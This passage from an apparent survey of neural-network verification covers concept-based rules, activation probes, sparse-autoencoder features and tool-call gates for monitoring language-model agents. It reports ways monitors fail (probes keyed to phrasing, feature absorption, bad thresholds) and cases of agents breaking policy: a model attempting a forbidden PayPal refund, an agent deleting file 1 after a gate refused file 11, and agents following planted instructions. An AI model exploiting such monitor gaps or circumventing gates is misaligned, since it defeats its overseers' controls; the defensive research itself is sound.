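When g defines the concept, the theorem is that f and g agree, in the sense the rule requires, on every input in the stated region. This doesn't show whether g accurately identifies the concept in the real world.

Suppose two numbers between 0 and 1 describe each image: s, how much an object is shaped like a person, and r, how reflective it is. The specification network g outputs "pedestrian" when s − r is above 0.5, and the policy network f brakes when s − r is above 0.4. Both networks learned from images in which reflective objects were nearly always signs and posts. The rule "if g outputs 'pedestrian', f brakes" is easy to prove for every possible image, because any number above 0.5 is also above 0.4.

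Now a road worker in high-visibility clothing steps into the road, with s = 0.9 and r = 0.8. The difference is 0.1, so g does not detect a pedestrian and f does not brake. The proof is still correct. When a pedestrian is present, there are four possibilities:

| Specification network | Policy | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| detects the pedestrian | brakes | rule holds |
| detects the pedestrian | drives on | counterexample |
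| misses the pedestrian | brakes | rule holds |
| misses the pedestrian | drives on | rule holds |

The verifier can't find the accident in the last row. If g learned its concept only from stop and go labels, it might also have a reasoning shortcut and output "pedestrian" for red lights. To make shared errors less likely, Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators could supply specification networks as a common reference.

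The proof still has some value, because it rules out the second row. Whenever f fails to brake for a pedestrian, g has also missed that pedestrian, so f can't miss a larger share of pedestrians than g. If a regulator has found that g misses 1 percent of pedestrians under certain conditions, f fails to brake for at most 1 percent under the same conditions, provided the proof covers images taken under those conditions. A manufacturer could update f and prove the rule again without collecting new labelled images.

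However, the car could get the same guarantee more simply by running g while driving and braking whenever g outputs "pedestrian", which requires no proof about f. Verification is more useful than this if g is too slow to run in the car, but large, slow networks are also the hardest to verify. For now, the main benefit of verification may be the counterexamples, since each one is an image on which at least one of the two networks is probably wrong.

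### Concepts as directions in a vision-language model

Training a specification network for each concept requires labelled images. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) instead defines concepts using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns each image or text into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers, and the embeddings of an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. To define "metallic", the paper averages the embeddings of many captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The closer an image's embedding is to the direction of this average, the more metallic the image is considered.

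Their specification language, Con<sub>spec</sub>, compares two concepts rather than asking whether one is present, so it needs no threshold. The statement "wheels > ears" means that an image is closer to "wheels" than to "ears". Another kind of statement gives the class the network predicts, and the language joins the two kinds with "and", "or" and "not". An example is:

predict(truck) → wheels > ears

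A network that obeys this rule calls something a truck only when its representation of the image contains more of "wheels" than of "ears".

The network they checked was ResNet18, an image classifier that is much too large for the solver used by Xie and colleagues. Its last layer receives 512 numbers, w, that summarise the image. Mangal and colleagues fitted a linear map, z = Mw + d, which converts this summary into CLIP's embedding of the same image as closely as possible. On test images the map accounted for about 79 percent of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. If q<sub>wheels</sub> and q<sub>ears</sub> are the two concept directions, scaled to length 1, then "wheels > ears" means:

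(Mw + d) · q<sub>wheels</sub> > (Mw + d) · q<sub>ears</sub>

Both sides are weighted sums of the numbers in w. The last layer of ResNet18 is linear, so the condition "the network predicts truck" also consists of weighted sums. A solver can therefore search for a w that the network classifies as a truck even though "ears" is at least as strong as "wheels". Each search took no more than a few seconds. The solver handles only the map and the last layer, which has 5,130 parameters, and treats the rest of ResNet18 as a black box.

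The solver also needs a region to search. Mangal and colleagues took the images that the network classified as trucks, recorded the lowest and highest value of each of the 512 numbers, and searched the box between these limits. This box includes many points that do not represent trucks. For example, if one image has the values (0, 1) in two positions and another has (1, 0), the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which may not correspond to any image.

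Mangal and colleagues used RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 images in ten classes with labels for 18 attributes, and tested only comparisons that held for more than 95 percent of the training images. The published results for trucks and cars are mostly negative. Smaller boxes had fewer violations, and different boxes satisfied different rules, but all the rules held at once in only three of the 21 smallest boxes, each containing a single input. When they checked CLIP itself as the classifier, the solver found a counterexample to every rule, even in the smallest region. They attribute many of the violations to noise in the regions and conclude that the rules hold only in small regions.

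Con<sub>spec</sub> is better suited to checking whether a network's answers fit its internal concepts than to checking whether either is true. Even a successful proof would not establish that an image contains a truck or wheels. The map computes the concepts from the network's summary of the image, so if the earlier layers misrepresent the image, the class and the concepts can both be wrong in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, ResNet18 classified a plane as a ship. CLIP recognised the plane when given the image directly, but classified it as a ship when given the converted summary from ResNet18. A rule about ships and their attributes could hold for this image even though it contains no ship.

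CLIP's concepts are also doubtful. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP's scores for images of the same class with and without a given concept. In 40 to 50 percent of cases, CLIP failed to tell them apart, often giving the higher score to images without the concept. This suggests that CLIP may score "wheels" highly for any truck because trucks usually have wheels. Mangal and colleagues validated their definitions by checking that comparisons such as "wheels > ears" hold for most images of trucks, but CLIP would pass this test even if it were recognizing only the truck and not its wheels.

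*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) also uses CLIP to build concept directions from captions, and adds a second linear map from CLIP's embeddings back to those of the vision model.

### Probabilities instead of yes or no

Xie and colleagues' rules require definite answers from the specification network. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, keep the scores and verify the probability that a rule holds. Their system has an object detector that scores "red light" and "car in front", and a separate action network that scores "brake" and "accelerate". The rule is that the car brakes if either object is present, and that it always does exactly one of the two actions. As in the circuits behind DeepProbLog and semantic loss, software turns this rule into arithmetic:

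P(rule holds) = (1 − p<sub>red</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>car</sub>) × p<sub>accelerate</sub> + p<sub>brake</sub>

If we replace the pedestrian in the running example with a car in front, scores of 0.9 for the red light, 0.2 for the car and 0.7 for braking again give a probability of 0.724. The formula uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the researchers attach it to the two networks as if it were a final layer. An ordinary verifier can then carry ranges through the whole system, from pixels to probability. Suppose small changes to the image could put the red-light score between 0.85 and 0.95, the car score between 0.1 and 0.3, and the braking score between 0.6 and 0.8. The lowest value the range method finds is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.607, so the image passes the experiment's limit of 0.5.

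Exact limits would be slightly better, because p<sub>accelerate</sub> can't be 0.2 when p<sub>brake</sub> is 0.6. But finding them can mean trying every combination of highest and lowest scores, and the number of combinations doubles with each concept. In a test on sums of up to six handwritten digits, the range method scaled far better than a hybrid that handled the logic exactly. With five digits, it proved 76.7 percent of the sums robust, compared with 78.3 percent for the hybrid.

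Manginas and colleagues then applied the method to dashcam frames from ROAD-R, the driving dataset with 243 rules. They used only frames in which the human driver had obeyed the rule. Each frame had 240 by 320 pixels in three colours, or 230,400 numbers, and both networks had six layers and were right on more than 96 percent of test frames. Checking a frame took less than a tenth of a second. The share that passed depended heavily on how much each pixel could change:

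| Largest change per pixel | Frames that passed |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest difference between two brightness levels in a standard image file is 1/255, or about 0.004. The largest change in the table is a quarter of that. The proofs therefore cover tiny disturbances inside the computation, but not a second photograph of the same street. The zero in the last row may be due to loose ranges rather than fragile networks, and Manginas and colleagues expect that training networks to be easier to verify would help a lot.

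As with a constrained output layer, missing a red light doesn't break the rule, and here it can even raise the probability that the rule holds. If the scores for the light, the car and braking fall to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.05, that probability is about 0.95, compared with 0.724 when the network detects the light.

Probability can also describe how often each input occurs. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, ask whether a rule holds with at least a chosen probability, given a distribution of inputs. Weighted model integration adds up the probability of all the regions in which a logical formula is true. Suppose that in the example with s and r, the policy brakes only when s − r is above 0.6, while the specification network still detects a pedestrian when s − r is above 0.5. An ordinary verifier finds a counterexample and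 stops. If all combinations of s and r are equally likely, the specification network detects a pedestrian with probability 0.5²/2 = 0.125, and the policy brakes with probability 0.4²/2 = 0.08. When a pedestrian is detected, the policy therefore brakes with probability 0.08/0.125 = 0.64. A developer learns much more from this result than from a single counterexample, but the result depends on the distribution being realistic, and for street scenes the distribution would have to come from a learned model.

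Morettin and colleagues suggest using a learned stop-sign detector inside such a rule but leave it to future work. Their largest experiments had three inputs and a network with three hidden layers of 32 units. One compared this network with an ensemble of decision trees around 100 test points. In the widest neighbourhoods tested, the two models agreed everywhere around 78 points, disagreed with a probability below 10 percent around another 10, and disagreed more often around the remaining 12. Those 12 took more than 50 minutes each to check on average, even with the faster versions of the method.

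### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a contest that still includes ACAS Xu, with about 13,000 parameters per network, alongside an image classifier with 138 million, though the tools may not solve every case involving the larger network. The second-place tool, vibecheck, was mostly the work of an AI coding system, Claude Code, over two months, so writing a competitive verifier no longer takes a team several years. The contest also introduced a new version of the field's standard specification format, which lets one rule refer to several networks and can therefore express rules like those of Xie and colleagues.

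One task in the contest shows how researchers avoid searching over every pixel. A generator network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. Its input is five numbers, the distance and four that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, but the verifier has to search only five dimensions. Another task uses a generator in the same way to check a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. As with the learned decoder in *Generate and Verify*, the results cover only the scenes that the generator can draw. In the vehicle task, the two networks were also trained together, which partly explains why they agree.

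Many robots and vehicles now use large general-purpose models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) consider these models very hard to verify directly because they are so large and lack a specification. They recommend that the models pass explicit symbols to simpler components, and that engineers verify those components and the connections between them. They present specification networks, which their co-author Neider helped to introduce, as one way to state what a connection must preserve. They also warn that an error in turning perception into symbols can invalidate the reasoning that follows, even when the symbols meet every format requirement.

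*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* applies a similar division to medical images. In this 2026 paper, a model writes its findings and a diagnosis, and a logic solver checks whether the diagnosis follows from the findings under clinical rules. The check catches a diagnosis that the findings don't support, but a report still passes if the model overlooks a fracture and describes the image as normal.

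## Applying logical rules to concepts found inside a language model

Today's largest language models are too big for the verifiers described above, but the developers who run one can record every number it computes. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, use this access to look for the pattern of activations that goes with a concept. A rule can then refer to the pattern instead of to the text. This is attractive for concepts such as "making a threat", which no list of words captures. A model that predicts text well has probably had to learn the difference between a threat and a weather warning, so a usable detector may already exist inside it. Such detectors also need little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway.

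### Three ways to find a concept

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. Each list has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026).

The simplest detector is a concept vector. A researcher averages the activations for texts with the concept and for texts without it, then subtracts the second average from the first. Suppose each token had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for threats and (1, 2) for other sentences. The concept vector would be (2, −1). To score a new sentence with activations (2, 1), the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in the vector and adds the results, which gives 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. The point halfway between the two averages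 scores 2.5. If that score is the threshold, the new sentence counts as a threat.

A linear probe uses the same kind of score, w · x + b, but training sets the weights w and the offset b so that the scores separate the labelled examples as well as possible. A few hundred examples are often enough.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites the activations a as a combination of a few items from a long list of features, then tries to rebuild the original from them:

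f = σ(W<sub>enc</sub>a + b<sub>enc</sub>)

â = W<sub>dec</sub>f + b<sub>dec</sub>

The function σ typically sets negative values to zero. The autoencoder is trained to make â close to a while keeping most of the features in f at zero. A common size is about 16,000 features. After training, a language model usually names each feature by describing the texts on which the feature is most active. A researcher using a probe or a concept vector chooses a concept first and then looks for its pattern, but an autoencoder's features are found before they are named, so the concept that a rule needs may not be among them.

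### From example sentences to a phishing alarm

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from computer security, where teams share written rules for spotting attacks. Its rules refer to 23 "cognitive elements", such as telling the user to click something, making threats, building trust and the topic of taxation.

For each element, GPT-4.1 wrote a few hundred short texts, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for "threaten." The monitored model was then asked to think about the element while revising each text, and the researchers recorded the activations for the tokens it generated. Feeding in the texts without asking for a revision gave activations that matched the element less well. The researchers took the activations from the attention part of the middle and later layers, which brings in information from earlier tokens. On Mistral-7B, a detector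 trained on these activations caught 95.5 percent of misuse on average, compared with 82.3 percent for one trained on activations from the other main part of the layers.

A small network learned from these recordings to give each element its own probability at every point in a text. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so the network can detect several elements at once. An element counts as true if its probability has passed its threshold anywhere in a window of text. In most of the experiments, the window was the whole conversation.

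The phishing rule is:

create_content ∧ (click ∨ provide ∨ personal_information)

Suppose a user asks for an email from a bank's security team. With invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.5, the check could go like this:

| Text the model writes | Create content | Click | Provide | Personal information | Rule so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your account is locked." | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | false |
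| "Click the link" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.25 | true |
| "to confirm your password." | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | true |

The alarm goes off at the second line. The system can then stop the model, replace its answer or alter its activations. An auditor can also look up which elements triggered the rule and at which words.

Even with perfect detectors, this rule would also match text that isn't phishing. A shop's newsletter with a link to its summer sale satisfies it. So does a conversation in which the model drafts a blog post and, twenty messages later, tells the user to click "Save". This happens because the formula requires the elements to be present but not to be related in any particular way. The paper also prints a readable version of the rule, which has "grant" as its middle option where the formula has "provide". These are different elements, so anyone who installs the readable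 version gets a different safeguard.

### Detection and false alarms

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse conversations of each kind, a third of which served to set thresholds, and 500 harmless ones on closely related topics. These are averages over the nine kinds, with Mistral-7B as the monitored model:

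| Method | Balanced accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 96% | under 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 (reads the text) | 93% | 3% |
| Classifier trained on whole misuse categories (uses activations) | 92% | 7% |
| RepBending (changes the model so that it refuses) | 87% | 2% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool (reads the text) | 69% | under 1% |
| CAST (uses a concept vector) | 59% | 60% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations not flagged, so a method that flags nothing scores 50 percent. Three other methods scored between 55 and 69 percent.

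We can learn little about activations from some of these comparisons. OpenAI's tool flagged almost nothing in five of the nine categories, probably because its policies don't cover things like romance scams. The category classifier and GPT-4, a text-only judge from 2023, are fairer comparisons. The gap between GAVEL and the classifier supports the case for small, reusable elements. GPT-4 and GAVEL both caught about 94 percent of undisguised misuse, with false alarm rates of 6 and 1 percent respectively. GAVEL usually did much better when users tried to disguise what they were doing.

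The GPT-4 results also suggest that the rules can be too broad. The rule for election propaganda requires only "creates content" and "electoral politics", so a neutral article about voting systems satisfies it. When GPT-4 had the rule definitions, it flagged 30 percent of the harmless election conversations. Without them it flagged none, but it also missed more of the propaganda.

False alarms were more common in ordinary conversations. GAVEL flagged 8.8 percent of those from UltraChat, a collection of chats with an AI assistant, and 0.8 percent of those from DialogueSum, a collection of everyday dialogues. The category classifier did better, flagging 3 percent from UltraChat and none from DialogueSum. The paper's false-alarm rate for online-shopping scams also varies, from 0 percent in the main comparison to 4 percent in the comparison with GPT-4 and 14 percent in the test of where to record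 activations. GAVEL detected 76 percent of phishing requests from an outside dataset when it used elements and rules that software had generated.

Rozenfeld and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Elements that are too narrow make rules unwieldy, and elements that are too broad bring back the false alarms. Smaller models sometimes gave noisier activations. Detecting violations that develop slowly requires better windows than a fixed stretch of text. They also concede that Boolean rules may look too rigid for abstract concepts, but argue that safety-critical uses need an exact definition of a violation, which a classifier trained on bad examples can't provide.

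### Rules built from unlabelled features

*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) builds rules from sparse autoencoder features. For each task, software ranks the features by the difference in how often they are active in positive and negative examples, then searches for a small formula that combines the best of them. On 24 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma-2-9B, formulas with about four features each were right 80.5 percent of the time. A probe that used all 16,384 features of one layer reached 81.7 percent, and the best probe on the raw activations reached 83.8 percent.

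Using logical formulas did not reduce accuracy. When Spanioli and David gave the same few features to more flexible classifiers, accuracy stayed between 80.4 and 80.6 percent. Accuracy depended instead on the choice of features. The short formulas could draw on all 42 layers and every token, while the probes they were compared with used only the last token in one layer. Under the same restriction, the formulas' accuracy fell to 74 percent.

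They did best on tasks where the answer depends on what a text mentions, such as spotting spam, where they beat the large SAE probe by 2.6 points. They trailed it by 5.6 points on tasks about relations, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The phishing rule had the same weakness, since a list of the concepts in a text doesn't record who is doing what to whom.

The names can also mislead, because machines write them, and Spanioli and David warn that they are sometimes vague or wrong. The names also play no part in choosing the features. One formula for spam is 96.8 percent accurate but requires a feature whose description is about handling media. Either the description is wrong or the spam in that dataset has a peculiarity that the formula relies on. Either way, the formula is less informative about spam than it seems.

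### Probes on unfamiliar data

Probes for harmful requests provide the strongest evidence that a detector can respond to something other than its named concept. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. The probes correctly classified more than 98 percent of new prompts from the same sources, but detected between 0 and 43 percent of harmful prompts from two other datasets.

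To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content and kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these prompts as harmful, with an accuracy of only 8 to 37 percent. After a language model reworded the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of prompts in harmful datasets. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, because the labels did not separate harm from phrasing.

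Better training data improves probes. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and the same question about a person. Tsatsos measured AUC, which is the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, and is 0.5 for guessing. On kinds of prompt left out of training, probes in four models scored 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a classifier that used only the text, so the probes were picking up more than words.

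Much of that advantage disappeared on prompts from another source, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, against 0.64 for the text classifier. They flagged 59 to 81 percent of the toxic prompts, at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions, and 29 to 42 percent of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. Thresholds carried over even less well, as one that caught 90 percent of unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in the new set.

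Changing the model hurt the probes' performance much less than changing the data did. Tsatsos applied the probes, without retraining them, to later models built from the same four. The probes' AUC on XSTest changed by at most 0.03, even though the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

Similar drops occur outside safety. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an ordinary probe trained on one set of mathematics problems reached an AUC of only 0.63 on another set, while a version that describes activations by their similarity to reference examples reached 0.75. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations, which a system like GAVEL has to monitor.

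GAVEL's detector could have learned to recognise the instruction to think about an element instead of the element itself, because its training recordings come from a model given that instruction. The tests are evidence against this, since detection was still high in conversations that didn't contain the instruction. Detection also stayed between 86 and 98 percent in Spanish and Mandarin for the four kinds of misuse tested, although all the example texts were in English. This is good evidence that the detector responds to more than particular words, but it could still be responding to a pattern that scams in all three languages share with legitimate sales calls.

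### Concepts that carry extra information

A concept can also be accurate and still carry information unrelated to its name. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models, whose answers are supposed to depend only on the predicted concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that gets better at predicting "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

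Suppose the model gives "young" a score of 0.81 when the team's name is visible and 0.89 when it isn't. Both scores round to "true", so a test of the concept finds nothing wrong. The next layer receives the exact scores, however, and can tell the two cases apart. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage with mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Leakage into concept i occurs when

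I(Ĉ<sub>i</sub>; Y) > I(C<sub>i</sub>; Y)

where Y is the answer, C<sub>i</sub> the true concept and Ĉ<sub>i</sub> the model's version of it. Concepts can also leak information about each other.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both kinds of leakage in four designs, with one training run each. Leakage about the answer was 0.05 in a standard bottleneck model and about 0.10 in two designs with richer concept representations, where 0 means no leakage. The fourth design scored 0.002, but only because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the answer from the image. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that a model uses its concepts properly. The measures are also still new, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) validated theirs mainly on synthetic data in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*.

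The usual remedy is a hard bottleneck, which passes on only "true" or "false". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls it a makeshift limit on what gets through. GAVEL and GateWatch both use one, so their formulas can't use small differences between scores. A yes-or-no value can still leak information through its mistakes, for instance if "young" is wrongly true mostly for men. GAVEL is less exposed to this because its detector learns the elements without learning which conversations are misuse. GateWatch selects features for their connection with the answer, so it favours any feature that leaks.

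### Features that split or go silent

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies another problem with sparse autoencoders, using a concept that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. In one autoencoder for the model Gemma-2-2B, "starts with L" had split into one feature for capital L and another for lowercase l. Splitting is fairly harmless, because a rule can join the two features with "or" once someone has found both.

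Another feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words, but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead, and it also encoded the first letter. This is called feature absorption, and it happens because training rewards the autoencoder for using few features. Representing the word "short" and its first letter separately takes two active features. If the "short" feature includes the letter, one is enough, and the autoencoder can still rebuild the activations perfectly.

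Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four exactly when they occurred independently, but when the second occurred only with the first, it learned "first but not second" in place of the first. The researchers proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation, and they found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) scores absorption at 30 percent if the main feature misses three of ten words that start with S and other features cover all three.

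Feature absorption can make a rule fail in the cases it was written to catch. GAVEL's rule for tax scams is "threaten and taxation". Its own detector learns from labelled examples, but suppose someone rebuilt the rule with autoencoder features, and a feature for threats about unpaid tax had absorbed the general "threaten" feature. "Threaten" would then be false in every tax scam, so the rule would miss them all. A rule that permits something when there is no threat would wrongly permit it in those conversations.

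Concepts that often occur together cause a different kind of mixing. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies autoencoders with fewer features than the data contains. In one experiment, a second feature occurred in 20 percent of the cases with the first feature and in 10 percent of those without it. An autoencoder under weak pressure to use few features blended part of the second feature into the first. Increasing the pressure prevented this, as did giving the autoencoder enough features for both. However, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in autoencoders that were larger or under more pressure, so both remedies make absorption worse.

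An accurate reconstruction also doesn't show that the features are right. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data built from 256 known features. The autoencoders reconstructed the data almost as well as possible, yet none recovered all the features, and only 0.42 percent of the possible matches occurred. Results on artificial data depend heavily on how it is generated, as the perfect recovery of four independent features shows. But only artificial data comes with a list of the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses 16,384 true features to measure how often each learned feature is active when it shouldn't be and inactive when it should be.

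### What changing the representation can show

A probe shows that information about a concept is present in the activations, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers change the representation and observe what happens to the output.

Chanin and colleagues did this for "short". They asked the model for the word's first letter and measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the others. Then they set one feature at a time to zero. Removing the "short" feature lowered this difference far more than removing any other. That feature stands for many things about the word, so in a second test they first removed only the part of it that pointed in the direction of the "starts with S" probe. Removing the rest of the feature then had no significant effect. The part that matched the probe was therefore what the model used to spell the word.

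Measuring accuracy could not have established this. A causal test can also expose a correlation that the model doesn't rely on, such as the phrasing that the probes for harmful requests had picked up. Tsatsos did not run a causal test, and Rozenfeld and colleagues evaluated only detection, so it is still unknown whether Mistral-7B uses the pattern for "threaten" when it writes a threat.

Causal tests can miss effects. Beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, the information about the first letter had already moved to another token, so changing the original token had little effect. The procedure for measuring absorption counts only cases in which one feature clearly dominates, so it misses absorption spread across several features. Each result has been shown only for the prompts that the researchers tried.

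A bigger problem is that even a perfect test shows only that a pattern influences what the model does, while a rule works only if the pattern is present exactly when the thing it is named for is present. If a model mistakes a fraudulent invoice for a genuine one, its pattern for "fraud" may be absent even if that pattern completely controls the model's behaviour. Conversely, a pattern that the model never uses could be a good detector, just as a thermometer reading is a good way to detect a fever but doesn't cause it. A causal pattern may be more likely to stay accurate on new data, because the model's own performance depends on it. This is a plausible reason to prefer causal patterns, but none of these experiments tests it.

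### Useful without a guarantee

Such detectors can still be useful because they slow the model very little and catch misuse that would otherwise get through. GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds that Mistral-7B needed for each token. Gemma-2-9B kept 97 to 98 percent of its speed with 1,000 GateWatch formulas running at once. Operators can also change a rule without retraining anything.

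*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) measures the benefit of adding activations to a monitor that uses only text. In a test on high-stakes requests, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5 percent, the text-only monitor caught 38 percent of cases, and adding activations raised this to 64 percent. In a test of predicting whether a model would refuse a request, the share rose from 61 to 72 percent.

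A weak detector is most useful as a filter. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are misuse. A monitor that catches 94 percent of the misuse and flags 8.8 percent of the rest, as GAVEL did in two separate tests, would raise about 89,000 alarms a day, and 99 percent of them would be false. Blocking all those users would be unacceptable, but the service could send the flagged conversations to a slower, better judge. That judge would have 91 percent fewer conversations to check and would still receive 94 percent of the misuse.

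The benefit depends on the threshold, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee a good one. Gao also tested monitors that predict whether an AI agent will carry out instructions planted in the data it processes. One had an AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to give a 5 percent false alarm rate, it caught none of 38 cases. For two other monitors, thresholds meant to give a 10 percent false alarm rate gave 19 and 20 percent on the test data. False alarms also add up over repeated checks, as a shield's risks do over many steps. If each attempt at a task has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten independent attempts is about 40 percent.

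Operators therefore have to set thresholds on data like their own. To be 95 percent confident that a threshold keeps the false-alarm rate below 5 percent, they need at least 59 independent harmless examples, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05. One of Gao's tests had only 23, so no threshold qualified and the monitor raised no alarms.

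## Restricting formal rules to facts that software can check

Some designers write formal rules only about facts that software can check exactly, such as the name of a tool, an amount, a recipient, a database entry, or the order of events. Software can read the amount of a refund exactly because it is a number in the command that issues the refund, whereas a phishing detector can be wrong. These rules need no concept extractor, so they avoid thresholds and reasoning shortcuts. The symbol "refund" is true exactly when the system issues a refund, whatever happens inside the language model. The approach works only if the policies people care about can be expressed in such facts and someone translates them correctly.

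### How a gate handles a tool call

An agent built on a language model acts through tools, which are functions that other software runs for it. To cancel booking B7, the model writes a tool call such as cancel_reservation(reservation_id = "B7"). A gate, also called a policy engine, intercepts the call before the tool runs. It checks the call against the rules, looking up any records the rules mention, and then allows or blocks it. If the gate blocks the call, the agent typically receives an error message explaining why and can try something else.

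Without a gate, the rules are only instructions in the model's prompt, which models don't always follow. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its prompt and still attempted the PayPal refund. The paper's system, Agent-C, blocks the refund call because the account doesn't match the one on the order.

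A gate is only as reliable as its record of events. The gate in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) accepts facts from tool results and the user's own messages, but never from the agent's claims. If the agent reads a malicious document and wrongly concludes that the user has approved a transfer, the record still contains no approval. Each decision takes about 3 microseconds and requires no call to a language model.

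### One policy from sentence to code

Take the policy "refund no more than was paid, after the booking was looked up". In Agent-C's rule language, it could read:

before(refund(booking = b, amount = a), True, get_booking(booking = c), c == b && a <= state(amount_paid(b)))

The word "True" means that the rule applies to every refund. Agent-C translates such rules into first-order logic, which adds "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) to the connectives used so far:

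∀t [refund at t → ∃t′ < t (lookup at t′ ∧ same booking ∧ amount ≤ amount paid)]

In words, every refund needs an earlier lookup of the same booking, and its amount must not exceed what the database shows as paid. Suppose a customer paid $200 for booking B7 and the agent proposes these calls in order:

| Proposed call | Earlier lookup of B7? | Amount at most $200? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund B7, $200 | no | yes | blocked |
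| get_booking B7 | – | – | allowed |
| refund B7, $250 | yes | no | blocked |
| refund B7, $200 | yes | yes | allowed |
| refund B7, $200 | yes | yes | allowed |

The last line results from a mistake in translating the sentence into a formula. The customer has now received $400 because the formula limits each refund separately, but anyone reading the sentence would take it to limit the total. The developers can fix this by making the database function return the amount paid minus earlier refunds.

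"Refund", "booking", "paid" and "after" all became exact facts, but "looked up" only partly did. Software can confirm that the agent requested the record, but not that it took the contents into account. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by requiring the refund amount to derive from the lookup result, which rules out an invented number. That rule alone doesn't limit the amount, so a refund of twice the fare could satisfy it.

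Other policies contain words that don't correspond exactly to anything software can check. For example, under the airline policy in a widely used test, travel insurance covers a cancellation for health reasons. Software can check whether the customer gave illness as the reason, but not whether the customer was ill.

User consent is also difficult to check. Agent-C adds a tool called action_confirmed, which records that the user has approved an action. The gate can check exactly whether the agent called this tool, but the language model still judges whether the user agreed. Yu and colleagues look for consent in the user's messages instead, but a text match can be correct without showing consent. One of their rules lets the agent delete a file if the user's request names it, which the gate checks by searching the request for the file's identifier. In one simulated run, the user asked for file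 11 to be deleted and the gate refused. The agent then deleted file 1, which the gate allowed because the request contained a "1" as a list number.

### How five systems write and check rules

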